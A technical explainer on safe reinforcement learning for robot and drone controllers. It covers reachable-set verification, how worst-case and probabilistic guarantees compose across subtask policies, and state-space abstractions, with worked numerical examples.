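# Safe reinforcement learning with verified subtask policies and state-space abstractions

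## What is being guaranteed, and why one policy for the whole task is hard to verify

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train a controller by trial and error when some mistakes are unacceptable. The controller may operate a car, a drone or a robot arm, and in current work it is usually a neural network. Engineers can measure the network's average performance, but proving that it will never take a particular harmful action is much harder, and the difficulty grows with the length of the task. One response is to divide the task into short subtasks, train a separate network for each, and verify each network separately.

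### A robot in nine rooms

Stochastic Nine Rooms, a small test environment used in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023), contains all the elements of the problem. Walls divide a square floor, three units on each side, into nine rooms. A robot starts somewhere in a small square in the middle of one corner room and must reach a small square in the opposite corner room without touching a wall.

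The *state* of the robot is whatever one must know to work out what happens next, here just its two position coordinates. The *action* is a push in each of the two directions, with a strength between −1 and 1. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that picks an action from the state. The *disturbance*, ω, is the part of the motion that the policy does not control: in the nine rooms, random noise at every step. The *dynamics model* ties these together in one equation, which gives the next state from the present one:

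xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ), ωₜ)

In the nine rooms, the robot moves under f by a tenth of the chosen push, plus noise, so crossing the floor would take around twenty steps at full strength even without walls. The policy and dynamics form a *closed loop* because each action changes the state and the new state determines the next action.

What the robot has to do is a *reach-avoid task*: reach a target set of states without passing through an unsafe set.

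### Why a high reward proves nothing about unseen states

In *reinforcement learning*, the designer defines a reward, a number the policy receives at each step. For the robot, the reward would rise near the target, and Žikelić and colleagues subtract a penalty when the robot comes close to a wall. The training program runs many partly random attempts and adjusts the network to increase the expected reward.

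Expected reward is an average, so it can be excellent even if a few runs crash into a wall. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when a vehicle's safety enters only through the reward, it holds in expectation and is not assured in states unlike those met in training. Training visits finitely many of the infinitely many positions on the floor, and nothing in the procedure limits what the network does at the others.

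Even extensive testing can miss rare failures. A policy that hits a wall once in 10,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 test runs without hitting one. Random testing also hardly ever produces some kinds of failure. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) studied a rover that misjudges its position and heading in the dark. From every state on a grid, they simulated 10,000 runs with random errors and kept the worst result. The estimates settled after the first 1,000 runs from each state, yet they missed many states from which the rover could collide. This is probably because dangerous error sequences repeatedly push the rover in the same direction, which random errors seldom do.

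Engineers can deliberately search for failures instead of waiting for them. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, call this falsification and distinguish it from verification. One failing run proves that a policy can fail, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

### Checking one decision and checking the closed loop

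*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise from multi-step verification. Step-wise verification covers a single decision and checks whether the network chooses a forbidden action for any input in a given set. In the survey's example, an obstacle is directly ahead and the sensor readings may be off by a limited amount, so the check must show that the network never picks "forward" for any reading in that range. Step-wise verification needs no model of the environment, and its tools are the most mature in the field.

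The multi-step question is whether the whole closed loop, started from any state in the starting set, stays out of the unsafe set at every later time. A good answer to the first question does not settle this one. A robot may never steer straight at a wall in any state and still drift into one over fifty steps, and Marzari and colleagues warn of this compounding. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) verified a model racing car that steered by laser range readings. The network accounted for only about 10 per cent of the verification time. Most of the rest was spent on the car and, above all, on how its readings depend on the surrounding walls.

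The usual tool for the multi-step question is the *reachable set*: all the states in which the system can be after a given number of steps, from any state of the starting set. If no reachable set touches a wall on the way, no run does. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, sets out the standard computation. Write g(x) = f(x, π(x)) for one step of the closed loop, leaving the disturbance aside. The exact set g(Xₜ) is in general out of reach for a nonlinear system with a network in it, so the program computes a larger and simpler set that certainly contains it, an *over-approximation*:

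X̂ₜ₊₁ ⊇ g(X̂ₜ)

Then it applies the same calculation to X̂ₜ₊₁, and so on to the end of the task.

If the over-approximation stays clear of the walls, so does the robot. If it overlaps a wall, the robot may or may not be able to hit that wall, because the set can include positions the robot can't reach.

### How the error grows

Each step of the calculation starts from a set of states that is already too large. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) describes two overestimates per step. The program must first overestimate the range of actions that the network might choose anywhere in the current set. It then overestimates the range of states those actions might lead to. As the set grows, the network's behaviour varies more across it, so the bound on its actions becomes looser and the next set grows further.

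A worked example from Tian and colleagues shows how abruptly the error margins can grow. An agent starts in a region 0.2 units wide and heads for a goal region 0.4 units wide. Between the third and fourth steps, the error margin on the network's output grows from ±0.98 to ±4.47. The margin on the agent's motion grows from ±0.17 to ±0.46, which makes it more than twice as wide as the goal. A thousand simulated runs stay within much smaller boxes throughout. Tian and colleagues picked this harsh case to motivate their own method, but the mechanism is general.

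Part of the error comes from the shape used to store the sets. Suppose the program stores every set as an upright box, and the true system rotates the set by 45 degrees at each step without enlarging it. The smallest upright box around a tilted square has sides √2 times as long as the square's. At the next step the program rotates that box and encloses it in a new one, so the sides are 32 times too long after ten steps and 1,024 times too long after twenty. This is the *wrapping effect*, which *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) describes as more pronounced with a neural network in the loop. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) traces the compounding to re-boxing at every step. Calculating several steps together avoids some of the error, and so does splitting the set into smaller pieces.

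Real systems rarely behave as badly as the turning square. For one small network steering a rover, Lin and colleagues computed the set of states from which a collision is possible, using both a popular box-based tool and a tighter method. The box-based set was 1.86 times as large for a horizon of half a second and 3.17 times as large for two and a half seconds. Since the tighter method also overestimates the set here, the true excess is probably greater. The tighter method uses a grid of a million points, and the computation it needs multiplies with every added dimension of the state.

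Newer tools have not removed the problem. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) trained networks to keep their reachable sets small, then computed those sets for a quadrotor drone over up to five times the original horizon. In continuous time, 42 per cent of the runs ended with sets of infinite size. A set that contains every state is a correct bound but gives no information. Splitting the starting set reduced the share to 24 per cent. An older tool they tested returned infinite sets in up to 95 per cent of cases, over a much shorter horizon.

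The same work also contains a counter-example. For six drones coupled as if by springs, with 72 state variables in total, the sets computed after 100 steps (two seconds of flight) were on average only 1.37 times as wide in position as those found by dense sampling. A large number of steps therefore does not by itself rule out a proof. How fast the error grows depends on the system, how the network was trained and how much splitting the available computing power allows, so the error is not guaranteed to stay small over a long task.

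According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), bounds of this kind also become so loose for larger networks that they suit only controllers of a few hundred neurons. In that paper's method, a large unverified network proposes the route and a small verified controller keeps the vehicle close to it, which yields proofs over hundreds of steps.

### Three strengths of guarantee

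"Verified" covers claims of quite different strength, and each rests on its own assumptions about the dynamics model.

The strongest is a *worst-case proof*, which covers every disturbance within stated limits. Lin and colleagues write it as follows, where ξ(τ) is the state at time τ, T the end of the horizon, e and d any permitted sequences of estimation errors and disturbances, and F the set of failure states:

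for all τ ≤ T, all e and all d: ξ(τ) ∉ F

A reach-avoid task also requires the state to enter the target set. The proof assumes that the equation f is correct, or at least that any error in it stays within the disturbance limits. It needs no probabilities, but someone has to choose the limits. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, Lin and colleagues based them on the vision network's errors on simulated runway images. The proof succeeded with limits wide enough to cover 99.68 per cent of those errors, but with limits covering 99.7 per cent, the same controller was unsafe. Krasowski notes that only a probabilistic guarantee is possible for a disturbance with no upper limit.

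A *probabilistic certificate* proves a lower bound p on the chance of success, from every state in the starting set X₀:

P(reach the target and avoid the unsafe set | start at x₀) ≥ p, for all x₀ ∈ X₀

This probability bound is still proved, not estimated from test runs. The proof relies on a function of the state whose properties a program has checked over the whole region concerned. Žikelić and colleagues assume a known and continuous dynamics function, a closed and bounded state space, and noise drawn independently at each step from a known distribution. A worst-case proof requires less knowledge of the noise, because its limits are enough. The bound is a minimum, so a policy with a proved 70 per cent chance of success may succeed far more often.

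The weakest of the three is an *estimate from sampled runs*, with an error limit and a confidence level. If a policy fails with probability above ε, the probability of N runs in a row without a failure is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. For N = 299 and ε = 0.01, this limit is just under 5 per cent, so after 299 runs without a failure we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the policy's failure probability is at most 1 per cent. Statisticians call this a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound.

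The estimate requires no equations, only a simulator or a machine to run. The runs must be independent, and their starting states and disturbances must come from the same distribution as in later use. Because the result is an average over starting states, it can be good even if the policy does badly from a small region of them. Žikelić and colleagues also point out that a failure must be observable within a finite run, so this method cannot confirm that a robot will wander forever without reaching its target.

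Both kinds of proof are about a model, so they apply to the real machine only as far as the model matches it. Ivanov and colleagues tested their verified controllers on the real car in a hallway, after covering the reflective surfaces that confuse a laser sensor. The car drove safely about 90 per cent of the time. Faulty sensor readings, which the model left out, caused the crashes, and the car crashed more often with the surfaces uncovered. Where the dynamics model is a learned network, as in part of Shen and Chou's work, the guarantee applies to that network and not directly to the robot.

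### Dividing the task

Some researchers don't verify the finished policy. Krasowski judges verification infeasible for many vehicle tasks because there are too many possible situations, and instead has a program check each action just before the vehicle takes it. The subtask approach still completes the proof before deployment, but reduces what the proof has to cover.

The designer defines *abstract regions*, each a set of states that planning treats as a single place, such as a small square in the middle of each room. These regions are the nodes of an *abstract graph*, and an edge connects two regions if the robot is to travel from one to the other. Each edge has its own *subtask policy* and proof. The proof specifies an *entry set*, where the policy may start, and an *exit set*, where it must end. The separate proofs combine into a proof for the route only if each policy ends inside the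 entry set of the next.

Splitting the task into subtasks keeps error in the reachable-set calculation from building up over the whole route. The computed set is larger than the true one, but if it still fits inside the next region when the robot arrives, the next proof can start from that region and the earlier error doesn't carry over. A route of two hundred steps can then be verified with, say, ten proofs of twenty steps each.

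Splitting a task can also produce better policies, which matters because no method can verify that a policy is safe if it hits walls. Žikelić and colleagues first trained a single policy to cross all nine rooms. It occasionally hit a wall, and their procedure, which searches for a probabilistic certificate rather than computing reachable sets, ran out of time without finding one. They then split the task at the room centres and allowed four hours for each passage. Verification failed on some passages, but three of the verified ones formed a route from the start to the target.

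## When guarantees for subtasks add up to a guarantee for the task

The three verified passages across the nine rooms made one verified route because each passage ended in the same small square in which the next one began. Write Iᵢ for the entry set of subtask i, Fᵢ for its exit set and πᵢ for its policy. Worst-case proofs for n subtasks join into one if

Fᵢ ⊆ Iᵢ₊₁ for i = 1, …, n − 1

The *containment condition* requires the set Fᵢ where each subtask ends to lie within the set Iᵢ₊₁ where the next one may start. The system starts in I₁, so the first proof guarantees that it reaches F₁. The state it reaches is also in I₂, so the second proof applies from there, and so on through the last subtask. If subtask i takes at most Tᵢ steps, the whole task takes at most T₁ + … + Tₙ.

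The exit set must lie entirely inside the next entry set. If only nine tenths of it does, the system may stop in the remaining tenth every time, because the worst-case proof doesn't establish where in the exit set the system stops. No proof covers what happens from that remaining tenth.

The entry and exit sets also have to describe the whole state, not only the position. In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021), a ball rolls through a labyrinth with lava in some of the rooms. The entry and exit sets require the ball to be within half a metre of a given point and moving at no more than half a metre per second. A ball that crosses the right point at two metres per second hasn't finished its subtask, and the next policy might not be able to stop it before it reaches the lava.

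For a fixed chain, containment matters only between neighbours. Neary and colleagues let a planner choose the order of the subtasks, so they need a condition on the whole collection. They call a collection of subtasks *composable* if, for every pair i and j,

Fᵢ ⊆ Iⱼ or Fᵢ ∩ Iⱼ = ∅

Each exit set Fᵢ therefore lies entirely inside or entirely outside each entry set. The same policies may start from every state in Fᵢ, so the planner can treat Fᵢ as one node of the abstract graph. States outside the target from which no policy may start go into a single failure node.

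### The product rule

With random disturbances, a subtask succeeds only with some probability. Let σᵢ(s) be the probability that πᵢ, started in state s, safely reaches Fᵢ within its time limit, and suppose a proof gives a lower bound pᵢ that holds across the entry set:

σᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ for every s ∈ Iᵢ

Now let Vᵢ(s) be the probability that subtasks i to n all succeed, starting from s. For the last subtask, Vₙ(s) = σₙ(s) ≥ pₙ. For an earlier one, Vᵢ(s) equals σᵢ(s) multiplied by the average of Vᵢ₊₁ over the states in which successful runs end. By the containment condition all those states lie in Iᵢ₊₁, where Vᵢ₊₁ is at least pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₙ, so the average is at least that too. Working back to the first subtask gives

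V₁(s) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ for every s ∈ I₁

The rule requires that the future depend only on the present state. A gust of wind that continues after the switch from one policy to the next violates this requirement, unless the model includes the wind in the state. The subtasks do not have to succeed or fail independently. The first subtask may leave the robot in the least favorable state of the second entry set, but p₂ holds for every state in that set.

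Neary and colleagues prove the same result for plans that choose among several routes. They build a small model of the abstract graph in which subtask i succeeds with probability exactly pᵢ and otherwise leads to the failure node. A plan's success probability in this model is a lower bound on its success probability in the real environment.

The bounds shrink quickly as the chain grows:

| Subtasks | Total if each succeeds with probability 0.99 | Needed from each for a total of 0.95 |
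|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.9830 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.9949 |
| 30 | 0.740 | 0.9983 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.9995 |

Ten subtasks with a success probability of 0.99 each fall well short of 0.95 for the whole task. Reaching 0.95 requires about 0.9949 from each, or one failure in 195 attempts. The subtasks don't all need the same probability. If one difficult subtask can reach at most 0.97, the task can still reach 0.95 if the other nine reach about 0.9977 each. If it can reach at most 0.94, any route that includes it will stay below 0.95, however reliable the other subtasks are.

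### Why the bound must hold from every state

Suppose the second policy always succeeds from 99 per cent of its entry set and never succeeds from a corner that makes up the other 1 per cent. Its success probability, averaged evenly over the entry set, is 0.99. If the first policy always succeeds but always ends in that corner, multiplying the averages gives a success probability of 0.99 for the chain, even though the chain never succeeds.

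Training can easily produce such a pair. The first policy typically earns its reward for reaching the region, even if it arrives in a poor position for the next passage. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) give the example of a nine-room environment where the middle region on the way to the goal contains a trap, a state from which the robot cannot recover. The trap is easy to overlook because the robot can still reach the goal from elsewhere in the region. Their program samples runs, and one of its possible repairs is to remove the states where failed runs started from the region. The region is also the target of the previous passage, so the policy for that passage then has a smaller area to reach. Sampling only finds traps that some run falls into, so the repaired region may still contain others.

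Multiplying the subtask policies' average success probabilities gives the exact success probability of the chain if each average is taken over the states in which the previous policies leave the system. The product applies only to that chain, because retraining the first policy changes where the second one starts and therefore every later average. A bound that holds from every state in the first policy's exit set still holds after retraining, provided that the new policy ends in the same set. Such bounds make it possible to verify subtask policies separately and reuse a verified policy in another route.

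### From a written task to an abstract graph

Designers seldom start from a list of entry and exit sets. They start from an instruction such as "go to one of these two rooms, then to the far corner, and keep away from the obstacle". SpectRL is a small formal language for instructions of this kind, and Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, show how to turn any SpectRL specification into an abstract graph. The language has four constructions, where b is a condition that holds or fails in each state and φ is a specification:

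- *achieve b*: reach a state in which b holds. The graph has a start node, a node for the region where b holds, and an edge between them.
- *φ ensuring b*: carry out φ while b holds throughout. The edges stay the same, but only runs that keep b true count as safe.
- *φ₁; φ₂*: carry out φ₁ and then φ₂. New edges lead from the final nodes of the first graph to the nodes that come directly after the start of the second.
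- *φ₁ or φ₂*: carry out either one. The two graphs share a start node.

In the paper's example, a robot starts in the bottom-left room S₀ of a nine-room floor. It must visit the top-left room S₁ or the bottom-right room S₂, then the top-right room S₃, and never touch an obstacle O. In SpectRL this reads

((achieve S₁ or achieve S₂); achieve S₃) ensuring not O

The "or" produces edges from S₀ to S₁ and to S₂. The semicolon adds edges from S₁ and S₂ to S₃, and "ensuring" adds the requirement to avoid O to all four edges. Each edge is now a reach-avoid task.

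Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the specification if and only if it follows a path through the graph, visiting the regions in order and staying safe between them. The number of nodes grows at most in proportion to the length of the specification, so translating long tasks still takes little computation. However, the graph has no cycles, and SpectRL only describes tasks that a finite run can complete, so it cannot express an instruction to patrol the rooms for ever.

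The graph represents the task and contains no information about the building. In the example, it has an edge from S₂ to S₃ because the specification allows that order, even though walls block the direct way. The training program, DiRL, tests an edge by training a policy for it and estimating the policy's success probability P. It then gives the edge a weight of −log P. Adding weights along a route is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so an ordinary shortest-path search finds the route with the largest product. An edge with a success probability of 0.5 has about the same weight as 69 edges with a success probability of 0.99 each.

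DiRL trains each policy from the states in which the best route found so far reaches that subtask, so its success probabilities are averages over roughly the right starting states. They are still estimates for one particular chain of policies. The equivalence theorem is about individual runs, so it does not make these estimates a guarantee for the policies.

A proof can use the same graph. Each region is both the exit set of the edges that lead into it and the entry set of the edges that lead out, so the containment condition holds automatically. The difficulty is then choosing how large to make each region, because a larger region is easier to reach but requires the next policy to succeed from more starting states.

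### When a region does not behave as a single state

A planner working on the abstract graph uses only the robot's current region. This is enough if the regions have the *Markov property*, meaning that the region alone determines the probabilities of what happens next. *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur, 2021) gives a simple example of why regions usually lack this property. A robot that can't reverse is standing in a doorway and has to drive into the room on the right. This is easy if it faces right, but much harder if it faces left, because it must first turn round. Defining a separate region for each heading would require infinitely many regions, because headings are continuous.

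Position has the same effect, because the robot is more likely to hit a wall near the edge of a region than in the middle. In the paper's experiments, a version of the method that did not address the problem performed badly, and robots often got stuck against walls at region boundaries, in states that were very rarely sampled during training.

A single success probability per edge is therefore a simplification. The product rule still holds, because pᵢ is a minimum over the region. The simplification matters more when a planner chooses the best route, since the route that looks best on average may depend on arriving at a favourable state.

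### Planning for the worst state in the region

Robust abstract value iteration, or R-AVI, the first of two algorithms in *Abstract Value Iteration*, deals with this by keeping a lower and an upper bound for everything that varies within a region. It uses *discounted* quantities: a reward that arrives t steps later counts only γᵗ times its size, with γ slightly below 1. For a subtask policy o that leads from region A to region B, let T(s, o, B) be the discounted probability of arriving in B from state s. A passage that certainly takes k steps has T = γᵏ. R-AVI takes the smallest value of T over all states s in A, written T_inf, and likewise the smallest expected reward r_inf, and then solves

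V_inf(A) = maxₒ [ r_inf(A, o) + Σ_B T_inf(A, o, B) · V_inf(B) ]

The result is a lower bound on the value of every state in A. The same equation with the largest values gives an upper bound. In each region, the conservative plan picks the policy with the highest lower bound. For a simple chain with a reward of 1 at the goal, the lower bound follows the product rule with discounting added.

Jothimurugan and colleagues also limit how much this caution can cost. Let ε_T and ε_r be the largest gaps between the upper and lower bounds on transitions and rewards, and N the number of regions. If Nε_T < 1 − γ, the conservative plan falls short of the best plan that uses the same subtask policies by at most

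[(1 − γ)ε_r + Nε_T] / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ − Nε_T)]

The condition is hard to satisfy. If a passage is certain to succeed and takes k steps from the best state of its region and k + 1 from the worst, the gap is γᵏ(1 − γ) and the condition reduces to Nγᵏ < 1. With nine regions and γ = 0.95, it fails for every passage shorter than 43 steps. A one-step difference in travel time is therefore enough to exclude most small examples from the theorem.

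A second theorem compares the plan with the best possible policy for the whole task, including policies that ignore the regions. It applies to deterministic systems with a reward only at the goal, and it requires the regions to be *bottlenecks*, meaning that every path from start to goal must pass through a sequence of regions joined by edges. Doorways meet this requirement, but a square in the middle of a room doesn't, because a robot can drive round it.

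The theorems are more useful for choosing regions than for producing numbers. In the experiments, small regions at the doorways gave the best results. Regions covering whole rooms did badly, as the first theorem would suggest, because their states differ so much. With small squares at the room centres, the robot trained quickly but learned a worse route, because it could no longer cut diagonally across a room.

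Computing R-AVI's bounds exactly is also intractable in continuous spaces, so the paper's main experiments use another algorithm, A-AVI. It plans with averages, observes where the robot arrives, retrains and plans again. A-AVI performs well but has no theoretical guarantee.

### Realizable Abstractions

*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) divides the state space into blocks and builds a finite model in which the next transition may depend on the previous block as well as the current one. This helps a great deal with the robot in the doorway, because a robot that has come from the left will normally be facing right. The transition doesn't depend on anything before the previous block, which keeps the model small.

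They then define when such a model is accurate enough to use. For each pair of neighbouring blocks, the *entry states* are those in which the system can cross from one into the other. Let h(B | s) be the discounted probability that a subtask policy, started in entry state s, leaves its block for block B, and V(s) the discounted reward it collects on the way. Let h̃(B) and Ṽ be the corresponding values in the small model. An action of the model is *(α, β)-realizable* if a single subtask policy exists for which

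h̃(B) − h(B | s) ≤ β and (1 − γ)(Ṽ − V(s)) ≤ α

for every other block B and every entry state s. The inequalities are one-sided, so the real policy may do better than the model but may not do worse by more than the tolerance. "Every entry state" plays the same part here as in the product rule.

The paper illustrates the definition with a grid on which the robot can enter a block at either of two places. The exit is 11 steps from one entry and 21 steps from the other. With γ = 0.95, the discounted probabilities of reaching the exit are about 0.57 and 0.34 (omitting a factor of 1 − γ that the formal definition applies to both sides). If the model assigns this transition 0.6 and the tolerance is 0.09, then 0.57 is close enough but 0.34 is not, so the action is not realizable. The remedy is to divide the grid into different blocks or use a less optimistic model.

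A model that predicted no success at all would satisfy the definition trivially. Cipollone and colleagues therefore add a further requirement, *admissibility*: the model must be at least as optimistic as anything a subtask policy can really achieve. If both hold, the best plan in the small model translates into a chain of subtask policies whose value is within ε of the best possible policy for the whole task, where

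ε = [α(1 − γ̄) + βN] / [(1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄)]

Here N is the number of blocks, and γ̄ is the small model's discount factor, which is at most γ. The number of concrete states does not appear, so the result also covers infinite state spaces. Each condition concerns a single block, so there is no need to optimise the chain as a whole.

The tolerances are very tight. With nine blocks, γ = γ̄ = 0.95 and α = 0, limiting the loss to 0.1 on a task worth at most 1 means that the discounted probabilities may differ by only about 3 in 100,000 on the scale of the grid example. The R-AVI bound gives almost the same figure. A smaller γ̄ relaxes the requirement, but the paper shows that γ̄ can be much smaller than γ only if the system stays in each block for many steps and rewards are sparse.

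Near-optimality also differs from safety. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal safely, a policy's discounted value can't exceed its success probability, so a lower bound on the value is also a lower bound on that probability, but it may be nearly useless. With γ = 0.95, a policy that always reaches the goal safely in exactly 100 steps has a value of only 0.006. For long tasks, the undiscounted product rule gives much more information about safety.

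The same paper proposes a learning algorithm, RARL, and bounds the number of episodes in which its policy may be worse than near-optimal. With Ā actions in the small model, f episodes needed to learn one subtask policy and an accuracy setting ε₀, the bound is

(2N²Ā / ε₀) × (f · N² + a logarithmic term)

This bound is polynomial, which is the point of the theorem, but it is large. The accuracy setting adds 3ε₀/(1 − γ) to the permitted loss. To keep that addition to 0.1 at γ = 0.95, with nine blocks and four actions, the leading term is about 31 million times f. The bound is a worst case, and a real task may need far fewer of the possible transitions. The paper reports no experiments showing how many.

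The sample bound also depends on assumptions that the user must ensure hold. The algorithm that learns each subtask must have a PAC guarantee. The initial model must be admissible and have realizable transitions, although RARL can correct rewards that are too high. RARL also learns each subtask policy for a distribution of entry states rather than for every entry state, so Cipollone and colleagues assume that a learned policy remains good enough when later policies change that distribution. They treat this as a marginal issue, but it is central to a safety proof because a change in where the robot enters a subtask can lead it into a trap that the average over entry states had hidden.

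### The objection that agents need training as a whole

All these results assume that a task can be divided and still yield a useful policy. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) argue for dividing only the evaluation. In their view, agents "must be trained monolithically to capture emergent behaviors", but engineers can still examine the trained policy one mission phase at a time. Their method adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an established form of hazard analysis that treats accidents as failures of control in the whole system.

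A policy trained on the whole task can slow down early to prepare for a later turn, or take a path that no designer thought of. Fixed regions rule out some of these solutions. In the room-centre experiment, for example, the robot lost its diagonal route. Nothing is lost when the bottleneck condition of abstract value iteration holds, but many tasks will not meet it.

But "must" is stronger than the paper supports. Senczyszyn and colleagues train one drone policy on a complete delivery mission and do not compare it with separately trained policies. The limited evidence from other work favors dividing the task, for simple navigation. Neary and colleagues needed under two million training steps to learn a labyrinth in separate pieces and roughly thirty million with a single policy. They say the comparison is unfair because the pieces came with known entry and exit sets. In Stochastic Nine Rooms,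 too, dividing the task yielded a certificate where the single policy had not. Both environments divide naturally into rooms, though, and neither result settles the question for a drone in a forest.

Evaluating each phase separately can leave the containment condition unchecked. The drone's obstacle test begins at a fixed distance from a tree, with the target on the far side, but it doesn't establish that the take-off phase ends in such a state and at such a speed. The drone passed all 20 runs without wind, 19 of 20 at a wind speed of 4.5 metres per second and 11 of 20 at 9. Even in the calm runs it came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, so there would have been failures if the reach-avoid task had included this margin. The paper nevertheless concludes that the agent is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second.

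Even perfect scores would have supported only a weak bound for the mission. With 95 per cent confidence, twenty successes in twenty runs imply a success probability of at least 86 per cent for starting states drawn from the tested distribution. If all three mission phases had this score, and the bound held from every entry state, the product rule would give a lower bound of 64 per cent on the probability of mission success. Senczyszyn and colleagues present the method as a way to find hazards where exhaustive verification is intractable, and do not claim a formal guarantee.

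The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests. The containment condition and the product rule require a separate proof for each subtask, but they still hold if the same network controls every subtask. A designer could train a single policy on the whole task, choose regions along the paths it takes, and verify each stretch from entry set to exit set. If one stretch fails verification, however, retraining the shared network changes its behaviour everywhere, so the designer has to redo every other proof. With a separate policy for each subtask, the designer can replace the one that failed and leave the rest unchanged.

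## How a verified reachable set narrows the starting conditions of the next subtask

When a subtask's entry set is a whole region, its policy has to succeed from every state in that region, including many that the previous policy never reaches. The verifier has already computed the set of states where the previous policy can end in order to check the containment condition, so the next proof can start from that set instead. This makes the proof easier, but the two subtasks then depend on each other.

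### The forward procedure

Suppose π₁ leads from a starting set X₀ to a region B, and π₂ leads onward from B. The forward procedure is:

1. Train π₁ from states in X₀.
2. Compute an over-approximation R̂ of the states in which π₁ can end, and check that none of the sets along the way touches the unsafe set.
3. Check that R̂ lies inside B.
4. Train π₂ from states drawn from R̂, and verify it from all of R̂.
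5. Treat the set in which π₂ can end as the starting set of the third subtask, and continue in the same way.

Since R̂ over-approximates the reachable set, a proof that holds for every state in R̂ also holds for every real handover. Step 3 ensures that the route still follows the abstract graph.

In the forward procedure, any excess in R̂ becomes part of the next starting set, so error carries over between subtasks, which doesn't happen when each proof restarts from a full region. The next subtask is still no harder to prove from R̂ than from all of B, because R̂ lies inside B and any proof that holds from all of B also holds from R̂.

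### A worked example

Let the state be a single number x that starts anywhere in [0, 1]. At each step π₁ halves the distance to 2, and a disturbance of at most 0.05 pushes x up or down:

xₜ₊₁ = 1 + xₜ/2 + ωₜ, with |ωₜ| ≤ 0.05

The policy runs for exactly four steps, and the target region B is [1.5, 2.5]. Each new set comes from applying the equation to both ends of the old one, then subtracting 0.05 at the bottom and adding 0.05 at the top.

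| Step | Reachable set | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | 1 |
| 1 | [0.95, 1.55] | 0.6 |
| 2 | [1.425, 1.825] | 0.4 |
| 3 | [1.6625, 1.9625] | 0.3 |
| 4 | [1.78125, 2.03125] | 0.25 |

The end set lies inside B and is a quarter as wide. It is exact here because the equation is linear and the sets are intervals. With a neural network in the loop, the computed set would be somewhat larger than the true one.

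Suppose π₂ succeeds from 1.6 upwards and fails from anything lower. No verifier, however good, can prove that π₂ succeeds from all of B, because B includes states between 1.5 and 1.6, where π₂ fails. The proof from [1.78125, 2.03125] succeeds. Even if the verifier overestimated the set by a further 0.096 on each side at every step, nearly twice the disturbance, the resulting set would still stay above 1.6.

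A designer who knew about the fault could instead retrain π₂ or move the edge of B. The forward procedure works even if nobody has found the fault, as long as π₁ never leads to it.

The result depends on when π₂ takes over. Suppose it takes over as soon as x enters B. If x starts at 1 and there is no disturbance, it reaches 1.5 after one step, and π₂ fails from there. The first value of x in B can be anywhere from 1.5 to 1.8, so the proof fails too. A set computed for the fourth step is valid only for a handover at that step. If π₁ may finish at different times, the verifier must include the states reachable at each of those times. Alternatively, the controller can wait to switch until x has entered the computed set.

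### What the narrower set costs

With fixed regions, engineers can train and verify all the subtasks at once on different machines. The forward procedure requires them to work in order, because each subtask's starting set is unknown until the previous proof is complete. If each of ten subtasks takes four hours to train and verify, the whole process takes forty hours instead of four.

A change to one policy can also invalidate the proofs after it. Suppose an engineer retrains π₁ to move more gently, so that it closes 40 per cent of the distance at each step instead of half. It now ends in [1.632, 1.979]. This range is still inside B, and π₂ would succeed from all of it, but the existing proof doesn't cover the states below 1.781, so the engineer has to verify π₂ again. If the end set of π₂ also moves outside its old limits, the third policy needs a new proof, and so on down the chain until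 a new end set fits inside the old one. Separate subtask policies then lose much of their modularity, which was a main reason to use them.

Several routes may lead into the same region. If a second route into B ends in [1.62, 1.70], π₂ must succeed from the union of that interval and the first end set. The verifier can check the two sets separately or enclose them in the single interval [1.62, 2.03125], which includes a harmless gap that no route reaches. In two dimensions, however, one route might end in the lower left corner of a region and another in the upper right. The smallest axis-aligned rectangle around both is then almost the whole region, so it barely narrows the starting conditions. Keeping a separate set for every route avoids this, but ten successive choices between two passages produce 1,024 routes, each of which needs its own set.

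A loop needs an *invariant set*, meaning a set to which the system always returns after starting there. Suppose a return policy halves the distance to 0.5 at each of four steps, with the same disturbance. From the end set of π₁ it leads back to [0.486, 0.689], which lies inside the original [0, 1], so the first proof applies again and the round trip can repeat indefinitely. If the return policy aims for 0.95 instead, x can come back as high as 1.111, where the first proof doesn't apply. The designer then has to enlarge the starting set and recompute the reachable sets for both policies. The upper end of the starting set settles at about 1.112. For a robot that estimates its position from wheel turns, the error may grow on every lap, in which case repeating the calculation never produces an invariant set.

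### Noise without a limit

The example assumed a disturbance of at most 0.05. If the disturbance instead follows a Gaussian distribution, any value is possible, however unlikely, so the reachable set after one step is the whole number line.

A set S that π₁ reaches with high probability can replace the exit set as the set of starting states for π₂. Suppose that π₁ ends safely in S with probability at least 1 − δ from every state in X₀, and that π₂ succeeds with probability at least p₂ from every state in S. By the product rule, the chain succeeds with probability at least (1 − δ)p₂.

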